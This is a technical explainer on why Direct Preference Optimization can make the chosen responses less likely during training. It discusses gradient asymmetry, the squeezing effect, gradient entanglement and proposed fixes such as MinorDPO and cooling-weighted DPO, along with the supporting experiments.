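On-policy data doesn't satisfy the premise either. If the reference model writes both responses in each pair, the responses together are a fair sample of its output, but the chosen ones alone are a biased sample because a judge picked the better response each time. The identity limits the average over both responses, so the chosen ones can still become more likely as long as the likelihood of the rejected ones falls further.

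Even a perfect fit wouldn't determine whether the chosen responses in the training pairs become less likely. The identity averages over every response the reference model might write, but a typical dataset contains only one chosen response per prompt. If that response has a log-probability of −100, the model could memorise it and make it far more likely while other good responses to the same prompt became less likely. The argument is therefore better suited to predicting a fall on new responses from the same source than on the training pairs, which the definition of displacement uses. In either case, individual chosen responses can still become more likely, because the argument concerns an average.

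The identity also doesn't determine how far the likelihood will fall, because it equates the average fall in log-probability with the KL divergence without fixing the size of that divergence. The divergence can be large even when the chosen response becomes more likely. In the three-response example, a policy with probabilities of 0.7, 0 and 0.3 gives the rejected response a log-probability of minus infinity. The average implicit reward is therefore minus infinity too, although the chosen response's probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.7.

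Razin and colleagues showed, using one-token answers, that a preferred response can become much less likely even when the DPO objective doesn't require it. They ran one epoch of SFT on the chosen tokens and then DPO on a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. In one case, they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No". Averaged over ten prompts, "Yes" started at a probability of 0.99, so it had almost no room to rise, but the model could have widened the margin by taking probability from "No" alone. Instead, "Yes" fell to 0.03 at its lowest point.

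Training Gemma 2B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.65 to 0.44, even though it had plenty of room to rise. Such falls also occur without SFT, and the DPO loss allows the preferred response's probability to move in either direction, so the cause must lie in how gradient updates change the model's probabilities.

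## Why does DPO lower the rejected response more than it raises the chosen one?

The DPO loss gives the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses equal and opposite weights. But several papers argue that DPO is biased towards suppressing the rejected response, and some attribute the drop in the chosen response's probability to this bias. Their arguments use the gradient with respect to probabilities, which behaves very differently from the gradient with respect to log-probabilities.

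### The gradient of the loss

The loss for one pair is −ln σ(m), where m is the margin. The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is −(1 − σ(m)). The margin is β times ln π⁺ − ln π⁻, plus a constant from the reference model, where π⁺ and π⁻ are the trained model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \ln \pi^+} = -\beta\,(1-\sigma(m)), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \ln \pi^-} = +\beta\,(1-\sigma(m))$$

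Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes ln π⁺ up and ln π⁻ down with the same weight.

The derivative of ln p is 1/p, so the gradient with respect to each probability is the same weight divided by that probability:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\beta\,(1-\sigma(m))}{\pi^+}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \pi^-} = +\frac{\beta\,(1-\sigma(m))}{\pi^-}$$

DPO's gradients on the chosen and rejected responses are not equal. In an example from *AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026), the chosen response has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one has a probability of 0.02, and the gradient on the rejected response is five times larger.

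In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) compared the loss's gradients with respect to each response's probability relative to the reference model. The two gradients are equal in size at the start of training, and the rejected response's gradient is larger whenever the margin is positive. They concluded that DPO teaches a model to avoid bad responses more readily than to produce good ones.

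Feng and colleagues also drew the gradient as a field of arrows over all combinations of the two relative probabilities. Where the rejected response is already very unlikely, the arrows point almost entirely towards making it even less likely. Where the chosen response is very unlikely and the rejected one likely, they point towards raising the chosen one. Where both are likely, the arrows are short, so training could stall. They inferred that DPO's outcome depends heavily on the state in which SFT leaves the model, but left experiments to future work.

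*3D-Properties* is named for three properties of DPO: a drastic drop in the likelihood of the rejected response, degradation into merely suppressing that response, and dispersion of probability to unseen responses. As the rejected response's likelihood, π⁻, approaches zero, the gradient with respect to π⁻ goes to infinity, while the gradient with respect to the chosen response's likelihood, π⁺, goes to zero. Training then does little to keep π⁺ up, and it falls along with π⁻ because the two responses often share many tokens and patterns.

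Training doesn't adjust probabilities directly, however. It adjusts the network's weights, and a change in a weight θ alters a probability by

$$\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial \theta} = \pi\,\frac{\partial \ln \pi}{\partial \theta}$$

The factor π cancels the 1/π in the gradient above. What remains is the update that training actually makes, in which both responses have the same weight again:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\,(1-\sigma(m))\big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi^+ - \nabla_\theta \ln \pi^-\big]$$

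If beta is 0.1 and the rejected response's log-probability falls by 60 while the chosen one's doesn't change, the gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability grows by a factor of about 6 × 10²³, but the rejected response's weight in the update shrinks by a factor of about 200. An appendix to *3D-Properties* acknowledges that the gradients on individual token logits are of the same scale for both responses, although the paper argues that the imbalance still matters for whole sequences. Chen and colleagues also note that DPO is balanced in log-probabilities, and they treat displacement as a separate problem.

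### Why suppression can run on

One asymmetry is that a log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit. A chosen token with a probability of 0.99 can gain only 0.01 in log-probability, so almost all of any large margin has to come from lowering the rejected one. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) considers a case in which the loss is ln(1 + (b/a)^β), where a is the chosen response's probability and b is the rejected one's. Raising a can't bring the loss to zero, because a can't exceed 1, but lowering b to zero can. A chosen response with a log-probability of −100 has more room to rise, but it would reach zero only if the model wrote that exact response every time.

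The DPO loss also has no minimum at any finite margin. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes DPO as a binary classifier whose prediction, σ(m), is trained toward 1 for every pair. The sigmoid is below 1 at any finite margin, so the weight 1 − σ(m) shrinks but never reaches zero. If the margin's growth per step stays proportional to this weight, the margin grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, and each further unit takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. IPO's squared loss instead sets a target for the relative gain in log-probability and penalizes overshooting it.

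Beta determines how far the two log-probabilities must separate before the updates become small. The table shows the relative gain at which a pair's weight has dropped to a given fraction of its initial value. The relative gain is the increase in ln π⁺ − ln π⁻ over the reference model.

| Beta | Initial weight | Gain at 50% | Gain at 10% | Gain at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 55 | 147 | 265 |
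| 0.04 | 0.02 | 27 | 74 | 132 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 11 | 29 | 53 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 5.5 | 15 | 26 |

A smaller beta gives each pair less weight at first, but that weight falls much more slowly as the relative gain grows. At a relative gain of 60, a pair has about 19 times as much weight with beta at 0.02 as with beta at 0.1.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, trained Qwen1.5-7B-Chat with each of these four betas. The log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell below their reference values every time, but fell less when beta was larger. Xie and colleagues stress that beta limits only the gap between the responses. Unlike the penalty in RLHF, it doesn't directly limit how far either one moves from the reference model.

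### Freely adjustable logits

None of this explains why the chosen response becomes less likely. The simplest test is a model with one prompt and one-token responses, in which each token's logit is a separate parameter. The chosen and rejected tokens have the same softmax denominator, so it cancels in ln p⁺ − ln p⁻, leaving the difference between their logits. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) uses this cancellation to show that DPO changes the two tokens' unembedding vectors by exactly opposite amounts.

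With free logits, a DPO step adds some small amount ε to the chosen token's logit, subtracts ε from the rejected token's and leaves every other logit alone. The log-probabilities then change by

$$\Delta \ln p^+ \approx \varepsilon\,(1 - p^+ + p^-)$$

$$\Delta \ln p^- \approx -\varepsilon\,(1 + p^+ - p^-)$$

The first expression is always positive because p⁺ is less than 1, so the chosen token becomes more likely at every step, no matter how unlikely the rejected token already is.

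This case is also asymmetric, but only mildly. With probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02, the chosen log-probability rises by 0.92ε and the rejected one falls by 1.08ε. If the rejected token were more likely than the chosen one, the chosen log-probability would change more. In plain probabilities, the chosen token gains 0.092ε and the rejected one loses about 0.022ε, so the chosen token changes about four times as much even though its gradient is smaller.

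Many policies have the same loss, and with free logits we can also work out which one training would reach. In the earlier three-response example, the chosen response has to become ten times as likely as the rejected one. DPO would reach that ratio with probabilities of about 0.79 for the chosen response, 0.08 for the rejected one and 0.13 for the third. If training continued indefinitely, the chosen response's probability would approach 1.

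Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, call the imbalance the root cause of DPO's limitations, including its tendency to favour responses outside the training data. But they assume that changing one response's logit leaves the others almost unaffected, partly on the grounds that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. For a single pair, their formula for DPO reduces to the factor 1 − p⁺ + p⁻, so it predicts that the chosen response becomes more likely.

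Their formula does allow a preferred response to become less likely if a prompt has several pairs. Suppose that response A, with a probability of 0.6, beats three other responses, and response B, with a probability of 0.1, beats a fourth. Each of the four losers has a probability of 0.01. At the start of training, A's logit rises three times as fast as B's, and B becomes less likely although it never lost a comparison. This can't happen in datasets with one pair per prompt.

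In the one-token experiments by Razin and colleagues, the preferred token became less likely even with a single prompt, which contradicts the free-logit prediction. A network's logits aren't free because they all depend on the same hidden embedding.

A toy model with multi-token responses shows how shared parameters can lower the chosen response's probability. Suppose a model uses the same logits at every position, regardless of the preceding tokens, and is trained to prefer "a b" to "b b". Both responses contain at least one b, so the difference between their log-probabilities is ln p(a) − ln p(b). A DPO step adds ε to the logit of a and subtracts ε from the logit of b. If p(a) starts at 0.5 and p(b) at 0.3, ln p(a) rises by 0.8ε and ln p(b) falls by 1.2ε. The chosen response contains one a and one b, so its log-probability falls by 0.4ε. The rejected response's log-probability falls by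 2.4ε, so the margin still widens.

Response length alone wouldn't make the chosen response less likely. If the model had a separate set of logits it could adjust independently for every possible prefix, the two responses would affect the same logits only up to the first token where they differ. The chosen response's tokens would become more likely from that token on, so its overall probability couldn't fall.

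*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses response pairs that differ in a single token. At that token, the loss raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. At the other positions, it can only move both log-probabilities in the same direction. *Stable Preference Optimization* shows mathematically that the chosen response can become less likely when the two responses are similar.

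### The Baichuan experiments

*3D-Properties* uses a simplified model to support the gradient argument. The model has four prompts and ten possible responses, and the chosen and rejected responses each start with a probability of 0.12. The chosen responses eventually become less likely, at the same time as the gradient on the rejected ones rises steeply. But the model is a three-layer neural network that uses the same weights for all prompts and responses, so its logits can't change independently, and the result doesn't show that the gradient imbalance alone causes the late fall.

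The researchers also used DPO to train Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on maths problems. For the on-policy data, the 33B model wrote eight answers to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst. The off-policy data used the dataset's own solutions as chosen responses and answers from Qwen1.5-7B as rejected ones. The table gives the change in average log-probability per token.

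| Chosen from | Rejected from | 13B chosen | 13B rejected | 33B chosen | 33B rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.050 | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2 | +0.051 | −0.306 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

In most of these runs, the rejected responses fell by more than the chosen ones rose. The exception is the 33B model trained to prefer dataset solutions over its own answers, where the chosen responses moved about twice as far as the rejected ones.

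In these results, the chosen responses became less likely only when both responses came from Baichuan2, which is also where the likelihood of the rejected responses fell least. Where it fell steeply, the chosen responses became more likely. This is evidence against the idea that a steep drop in the rejected response's likelihood makes the chosen one less likely. The two responses in these on-policy pairs are probably more alike, which would suggest that similarity is the cause, but the experiment didn't vary similarity separately.

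The on-policy runs also had the best test results. GPT-4 gave full marks to 37.1% of the 13B model's answers, up from 32.2% before DPO, and to 47.5% of the 33B model's, up from 44.5%.

### Weakening the push on the rejected response

If pushing down the rejected response causes the harm, weakening that push should help. *3D-Properties* tests this with Flex-DPO, which uses a separate beta for each response. Lowering the rejected response's beta from 0.1 to 0.08 barely changed the share of full marks on the maths test set, from 29.9% to 30.1%, and raised the share on a second maths benchmark from 80.2% to 81.2%. On Chinese poem writing, scores improved as this beta fell to about 0.08, then declined as it fell further. The researchers suspect that Flex-DPO behaves like SFT when this beta is very low.

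AdaDPO instead gives the chosen response more weight, to equalise the gradients with respect to probability. Exact equality is impractical for whole responses because, at a relative gain of 60, the chosen response would need e⁶⁰ times the weight of the rejected one. Chen and colleagues therefore average the ratio over tokens and cap it at 2. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with 16 combinations of beta and learning rate. AdaDPO's best length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.3%, against 46.4% for DPO. DPO was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions, but within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues leave open whether AdaDPO also reduces displacement.

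MinorDPO, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, limits the penalty directly. Its loss is

$$\ell = -\ln\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \max(0,\ \hat r(x,y^-))\big)$$

DPO keeps lowering the rejected response's probability, however small it gets, but MinorDPO stops once that probability falls below the reference model's. The pair then only raises the chosen response's probability, with a weight that shrinks as the chosen response's implicit reward grows. If the rejected response's probability rises above the reference model's again, MinorDPO resumes lowering it.

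This change rules out displacement, at least on the training pairs. In the earlier example, where the chosen response's log-probability fell by 20 and the rejected one's by 80, the DPO loss dropped almost to zero. MinorDPO ignores the fall in the rejected response, so its loss would rise from 0.693 to about 2.13. Since the subtracted term is never negative, the loss for a pair can drop below 0.693 only if the chosen response has become more likely. Because −ln σ is convex and decreasing, if training starts from the reference model and lowers the average MinorDPO loss over a dataset, the average log-probability of the chosen responses must have risen.

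Xie and colleagues compared MinorDPO with DPO and DPO-Positive on MetaMath, a set of maths problems in which the chosen and rejected solutions are very similar. The chosen responses became more likely under MinorDPO but less likely under DPO. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, MinorDPO had the best score in most settings and DPO in none. DPO did worse as beta decreased from 0.2 to 0.02, as expected if suppression had continued for too long. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a beta of 0.02 or 0.04, DPO produced models that repeated tokens so badly that Xie and colleagues couldn't score them.

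Xie and colleagues didn't include SFT on the chosen solutions in their comparison. MinorDPO comes close to SFT once the rejected responses have fallen below their reference probabilities, so some of its advantage may come from more training on correct solutions. They also warn that the weaker penalty may leave a model undertrained on some data, and suggest a higher learning rate to compensate.

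## What does pushing down an already unlikely response do to all the others?

Pushing down an already unlikely output frees almost no probability, but it can make nearly every other output less likely too. Only the most likely of the other outputs is certain to gain. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain why chosen responses become less likely during DPO.

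### One update in three factors

Ren and Sutherland start from a more general question: if a model takes one training step on one example, how do its predictions on another example change? Let x_u be the example used for the update and x_o the example we observe. For one-token outputs and a small learning rate η, the changes in log-probability are

$$\Delta \ln \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x_o)\, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\, \mathcal{G}(x_u)$$

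The left side is a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The factors on the right are easiest to read from right to left.

G is the loss residual, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on x_u. In SFT, it equals the model's probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the correct token and 0 everywhere else. It sets the direction and strength of the update, and it shrinks as the model gives the correct token more probability.

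K is the empirical neural tangent kernel, which determines how much of the update carries over to x_o. Its entries are inner products between the gradient of a logit on one example and the gradient of a logit on the other, taken with respect to all the network's weights. If the inner product is large, a weight change that moves one logit also moves the other. K therefore measures how similar the two examples are in terms of the model's gradients, which may differ from how similar they look to a reader. If training changed only the unembedding vectors, K would reduce to a single number, the inner product of the two hidden embeddings.

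A depends only on the model's current prediction on x_o. It turns changes in logits into changes in log-probability by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) calls A, K and G normalization, similarity and prediction gap.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and SFT trains the model to produce the last one. The residual is (0.5, 0.3, −0.8), so if K leaves the logit changes as they are, the logits change by −0.5η, −0.3η and +0.8η. Subtracting their probability-weighted average, −0.18η, gives log-probability changes of −0.32η, −0.12η and +0.98η. If K carries a fifth of the logit changes over to another example with the same prediction, the log-probabilities there change by a fifth as much.

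Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the two digits look alike. After many steps, the network gives "9" noticeably more probability than most other wrong answers for an image of a 4.

Each position in a whole response counts as a separate example, consisting of the prompt and the preceding tokens. The change at one position is therefore the sum of contributions from every position in the training response. DPO adds this sum for the chosen response and subtracts the corresponding sum for the rejected response, scaling both by β(1 − σ(m)).

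### A negative gradient on one softmax

To isolate the effect of the rejected response, Ren and Sutherland analyse a single softmax with fixed input features and apply a negative gradient to one output, with no positive gradient to balance it.

The log-probability of output y is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. A training step can therefore lower it by lowering the logit of y or by raising the denominator. Gradient descent does both. It lowers the logit of y and raises every other logit in proportion to that output's probability, because the likeliest outputs contribute most to the denominator. For a small step of size ε, every other output i changes by

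$$\Delta \ln p_i \approx \varepsilon\Big(p_i + p_y - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

Pushing down y raises another output's probability only if that probability plus y's exceeds the sum of the squared probabilities of all outputs. This sum is small when the distribution is flat and close to 1 when one output has nearly all the probability.

Suppose a model is continuing the sentence "The film was". The table shows its next-token probabilities before and after one step with ε = 1.

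| Next token | Before | After pushing down "dull" | After pushing down "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.80 | 0.895 | 0.753 |
| great | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.127 |
| fun | 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.060 |
| long | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.048 |
| dull | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

The squared probabilities sum to about 0.654. If training pushes down "dull", another token needs a probability above 0.644 to gain, and only "good" is that likely. It gains 0.095, of which 0.008 comes from "dull" and the rest from "great", "fun" and "long", which training did not target. If training pushes down "good" instead, all the other tokens gain, because the probability of "good", 0.80, is above 0.654.

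In this example, whether training pushes down the top token matters more than exactly how unlikely the target is. Pushing down "great", which has probability 0.10, would also raise the probability of only "good". The log-probability of "fun" would fall by about 0.50ε, compared with 0.59ε when training pushes down "dull".

Ren and Sutherland prove two results, which hold for a step of any size. The output that training pushes down always becomes less likely, and the most likely of the other outputs always becomes more likely. They describe the rest as trends:

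- Outputs that are already likely tend to gain, and unlikely ones tend to lose.
- The more concentrated the distribution, the stronger the squeeze. If one output has nearly all the probability, all the others fall.
- The less likely the output that training pushes down, the more the others lose.

They also state in their main text that the top output is guaranteed to receive most of the lost probability. They prove a weaker result, and the guarantee fails for a flat distribution, where they show that all the other outputs gain equally.

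They also simulated single steps with 50 possible outputs. When every output had a probability of about 0.02, pushing one down spread its lost probability evenly over the others. They then used a distribution in which seven outputs, numbered 5 to 11, were much likelier than the rest. Pushing down the most likely one, output 11, moved probability to outputs 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. Pushing down output 42, which started at about 10⁻⁵, made output 11 much more likely and every other output less likely, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was clearer with 1,000 outputs, though they suspect a larger effective learning rate contributed. A language model's vocabulary often has more than 50,000 tokens.

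A negative gradient also doesn't fade the way an SFT gradient does. The SFT residual approaches zero as the correct token's probability approaches 1, but when training pushes a token down, the residual approaches its full size as the token becomes less likely. In DPO, only the factor β(1 − σ(m)) weakens the push.

### Why the effect can survive in DPO

DPO always combines the push on the rejected response with a pull on the chosen one. If both act on the same prefix, their effects on the other logits cancel. The free-logit result then applies, and the chosen token always becomes more likely. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation.

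The two responses share prefixes only until they diverge. Suppose the chosen response is "Ask her first" and the rejected one is "Never do that". The tokens "Ask" and "Never" both follow the prompt alone, so the cancellation applies to them. After "Never", however, DPO pushes down "do" without pulling up any alternative. If "do" was already unlikely there, probability moves to whichever token is most likely after "Never". When two long responses diverge early, nearly every rejected token follows a prefix that the chosen response doesn't share.

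Ren and Sutherland's proof applies to individual tokens, and a long response can be very unlikely without containing any unlikely tokens. But DPO makes the rejected tokens less likely, so the squeeze should strengthen as training continues. This could help explain why the chosen response often becomes more likely at first, then less likely.

Changing what follows "Never" doesn't by itself make "Ask her first" less likely. The change has to carry over through K to the prefixes of the chosen response, and there it competes with the update that directly raises the probability of the chosen tokens. The proof doesn't show which effect is stronger. Ren and Sutherland leave a detailed analysis of this interaction to future work, so their explanation of displacement depends on their experiments.

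### Where the probability went

The researchers trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion, using 5,000 preference examples each from Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. From each training set they drew 500 examples as probes and tracked the log-probabilities of 14 types of response to each prompt. These included the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions, random English sentences and scrambled words. Some of ChatGPT's rephrasings changed the format but kept the meaning, while others changed the meaning but kept the format.

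For comparison, SFT on the chosen responses made them steadily more likely. The rejected responses and rephrasings of the chosen ones became slightly more likely and then less likely, while scrambled text became less likely from the start. Ren explains the rise and fall as two opposing effects. Learning the chosen response raises the probability of similar text, but it also lowers the probability of everything else because probabilities must sum to one. The first effect weakens as the residual shrinks, and eventually the second dominates.

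Under DPO, all the tracked types of response became less likely, including the chosen ones, although these rose briefly at first in some runs. How fast each type fell fits the decomposition. Chosen responses fell more slowly than their rephrasings, which DPO doesn't pull up directly, and rejected responses fell faster than their rephrasings. Rephrasings of chosen responses also fell more slowly than rephrasings of rejected ones, so both the upward pull and the downward push partly carried over to similar text.

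To find out which outputs became more likely, Ren and Sutherland used teacher forcing. At each position, they gave the model the preceding tokens of the chosen response, regardless of what it would have written, and recorded the log-probability of its most likely next token. The sum over positions rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs of DPO. SFT produced a smaller gain for the chosen responses themselves, raising their log-probability from about −130 to −90. For a 100-token response, the gain under DPO would mean that the typical probability of the top token rose from about 0.32 to 0.53.

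This is good evidence that DPO concentrates probability on the top tokens. Since the prefixes came from chosen responses, it also suggests that the squeeze reaches positions where DPO pushes the chosen token's probability up. It is weaker evidence that negative gradients alone caused this, because the top tokens also became more likely during SFT, though more slowly. The −63 isn't the log-probability of text the model would write, because each top token follows the chosen response's tokens rather than the previous top tokens, so together they may not form a sentence.

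The effect could explain why models sometimes repeat themselves after DPO. The most likely token reflects what the model already tended to write, whether or not people prefer it. As the distribution sharpens, other tokens are sampled less often, and Ren and Sutherland argue that this makes repeated phrases more common. They observed repetitive responses in their own DPO models, and Xie and colleagues observed them in theirs when beta was low.

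Ren and Sutherland also varied the amount of SFT before DPO, comparing zero, one and ten epochs at the same learning rate. The longer the SFT, the faster the log-probabilities fell once DPO began. They attribute this to SFT making the starting distribution more concentrated and the rejected responses less likely, both of which should strengthen the squeeze. But other explanations also fit the result. SFT raises the log-probabilities of the chosen responses, so they have further to fall, and the argument in *From r to Q* implies that they should fall after a good SFT fit whatever the loss.

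If squeezing is the main cause, displacement should also be worse with off-policy data, because rejected responses from elsewhere usually start out less likely than the model's own samples. Ren and Sutherland tested only off-policy DPO, so they couldn't compare it with on-policy training. In the Baichuan experiments and in Tajwar and colleagues' less controlled comparison, the chosen responses instead became less likely with on-policy pairs and more likely with off-policy ones. Squeezing may have contributed to those declines, but the rejected responses' starting probabilities can't explain why the declines happened only with on-policy pairs.

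### Whether the similarities stay stable

The decomposition describes one small step, but a training run has thousands, and K changes during the run because it depends on the weights. To add up the effects of many steps, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. This is weaker than the common assumption that K itself barely changes, which they think may be too strong for language models.

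They checked the assumption directly on the handwritten digits by computing K for 200 images, 20 of each digit, throughout training. The size of K still changed considerably after the first 30 epochs or so, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others remained fairly stable.

Computing K for a language model would take far too much computation, since it requires gradients for every logit at every position. Instead, the researchers calculated a lower bound on its size by dividing the observed change in log-probabilities by the sizes of A and G. The bound was fairly stable for the different types of response, under both SFT and DPO.

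This check is reassuring but indirect, because a stable lower bound doesn't rule out changes in K above it, and the size of K doesn't show whether an influence makes a response more or less likely. The researchers tracked the average direction of the changes separately and found that downward changes dominated under DPO. The assumption seems reasonable for explaining the order in which groups of responses rise or fall in short runs on small models, but it is less certain to support predictions about individual responses or much longer runs.

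### Squeezing in a vision-language model

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, looked for the effect in a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, which they trained to write image captions. They focused on easy negatives, which are rejected responses that the model already gives very low probability. They argue that the DPO loss reduces the push on these responses too slowly. For example, when σ(m) reaches 0.8, a pair still has 40% of its initial weight.

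Cooling-weighted DPO (CW-DPO) multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight approaches zero as the average log-probability of the response's tokens falls below a chosen floor. The researchers trained copies of the same model with DPO and CW-DPO on 10,000 simple examples and measured the change on 1,000 others.

| Measure | DPO | CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top token | Often above 80% | About 50–60% |
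| Total variation distance from the starting model | About 0.45 | About 0.15 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.25 | 0.08–0.10 |
| Caption quality (CIDEr) | 137.2 | 142.6 |

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. Expected calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. DPO roughly doubled this error from 0.12. CIDEr scores a caption by its overlap with captions that people wrote.

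These results suggest that DPO can make a large model's predictions much more concentrated, and that a weaker push on unlikely responses is associated with less concentration. But Zhang and colleagues use "squeezing effect" more loosely than Ren and Sutherland, applying it to a fall in entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) during ordinary SFT, which has no negative gradient. So a concentrated distribution doesn't by itself show that pushing down an unlikely output caused the concentration.

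Their ablations on the captioning test also support a smaller role for the cooling weight than they claim. Replacing the adaptive weight with a constant lowered the CIDEr score only from 142.6 to 141.5. Removing the first stage of their method, a modified form of SFT meant to keep the model from becoming overconfident, lowered it to 137.6. In their main experiments, GPT-4o made each rejected caption by slightly altering the chosen one, so many pairs probably shared long prefixes, and most of the squeeze cancels within a shared prefix.

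### Does the push determine what the model finally writes?

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025, revised 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues accept that the squeezing effect occurs in a single negative update, but they think it doesn't fully explain DPO. The most likely output may change as the model changes, and the positive part of the loss may strengthen or reverse the effect of the negative part.

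To separate the effects of the two parts of the loss, they collected the final model's responses to held-out prompts. Then, at earlier checkpoints, they estimated whether a small training step on each part would make those responses more or less likely. The estimate is the inner product of two gradients, and it closely matched the changes produced by actual steps.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters to forget selected information. When they used only negative examples, the training steps consistently moved the models towards their final responses, as one would expect if the downward push led to a stable endpoint, even though the loss doesn't specify a target response.

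DPO gave a different result. When Pythia 2.8B was trained on UltraFeedback after SFT and tested on held-out prompts from the same dataset, the positive part accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final responses, and the negative part had no clear effect of that kind. On prompts from a different dataset, the helpfulness subset of Anthropic-HH, the positive part moved the model towards its final responses early in training and the negative part moved it away, but later these effects reversed. Qwen3 1.7B showed a similar transition on those prompts.

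These findings count against the simple idea that pushing down rejected responses steadily moves the model towards the text it will eventually write, but they don't rule out squeezing in DPO. Each negative update could favour the current top token, but if that token kept changing, the test would find no consistent movement towards the final responses. The test also didn't measure the probability of the chosen responses, which squeezing could still lower without determining what the model finally writes.

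## Why does similarity between the chosen and rejected responses matter?

If the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses depend on the network's weights in much the same way, a DPO step that makes the rejected response less likely tends to make the chosen one less likely too.

Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities with respect to the network's weights. A DPO step moves the weights a short distance in the direction g⁺ − g⁻, so to a first approximation the log-probabilities change by

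$$\Delta \ln \pi^+ \approx C\left(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta \ln \pi^- \approx C\left(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \|g^-\|^2\right)$$

where C is the learning rate times β(1 − σ(m)), and the angle brackets stand for an inner product. The chosen response becomes less likely if the inner product of the two gradients exceeds the squared length of the chosen response's own gradient. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues derive this condition in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* and call the coupling between the two responses gradient entanglement.

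The inner product of the two gradients equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The table shows how the lengths and angle combine.

| Length of g⁺ | Length of g⁻ | Cosine | Change in ln π⁺ | Change in ln π⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.2 | +6C | −22C |
| 3 | 5 | 0.8 | −3C | −13C |
| 5 | 3 | 0.8 | +13C | +3C |

The margin grows in every row, as it always does to first order, because the gap between the two log-probabilities changes by C‖g⁺ − g⁻‖². The chosen response becomes less likely only if the two gradients are strongly enough aligned and the rejected response's gradient is longer. If the chosen response's gradient is longer, strong alignment makes both responses more likely.

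Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected response often has the larger gradient. One likely reason is that a token's gradient tends to grow as its probability falls, so DPO increases the rejected response's gradient by making that response less likely. This could also help explain why the probability of chosen responses often rises early in training and falls later.

### Pairs that differ in one token

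In *Smaug*, Pal and colleagues attributed likelihood displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few insertions, deletions and substitutions are needed to turn one response into the other. According to Hu and colleagues, *Smaug* was based on the observation that DPO could lower accuracy on such pairs.

Suppose the chosen and rejected solutions to a maths problem are identical except for one number in the middle, which is correct only in the chosen solution. Before that number, both solutions have the same tokens after the same prefixes, so raising the probability of those tokens in one cancels with lowering it in the other. At the number, DPO raises the probability of the correct token and lowers that of the wrong one. After the number, the tokens are the same but the prefixes differ, so the model may give the same token different probabilities in the two solutions. Pal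 and colleagues assumed that the model gives the shared continuation a higher probability after the correct number than after the wrong one.

Under that assumption, the shared tokens after the number become less likely. Suppose the next shared token has a probability of 0.9 after the correct number and 0.6 after the wrong one, and one other token has the remaining probability. For a step of size ε, the chosen response raises the shared token's logit by only 0.1ε, because the token's probability there is already high. The rejected response lowers it by 0.4ε. If the rejected response's effect carries over in full to the chosen response, the shared token's log-probability there falls by 0.06ε.

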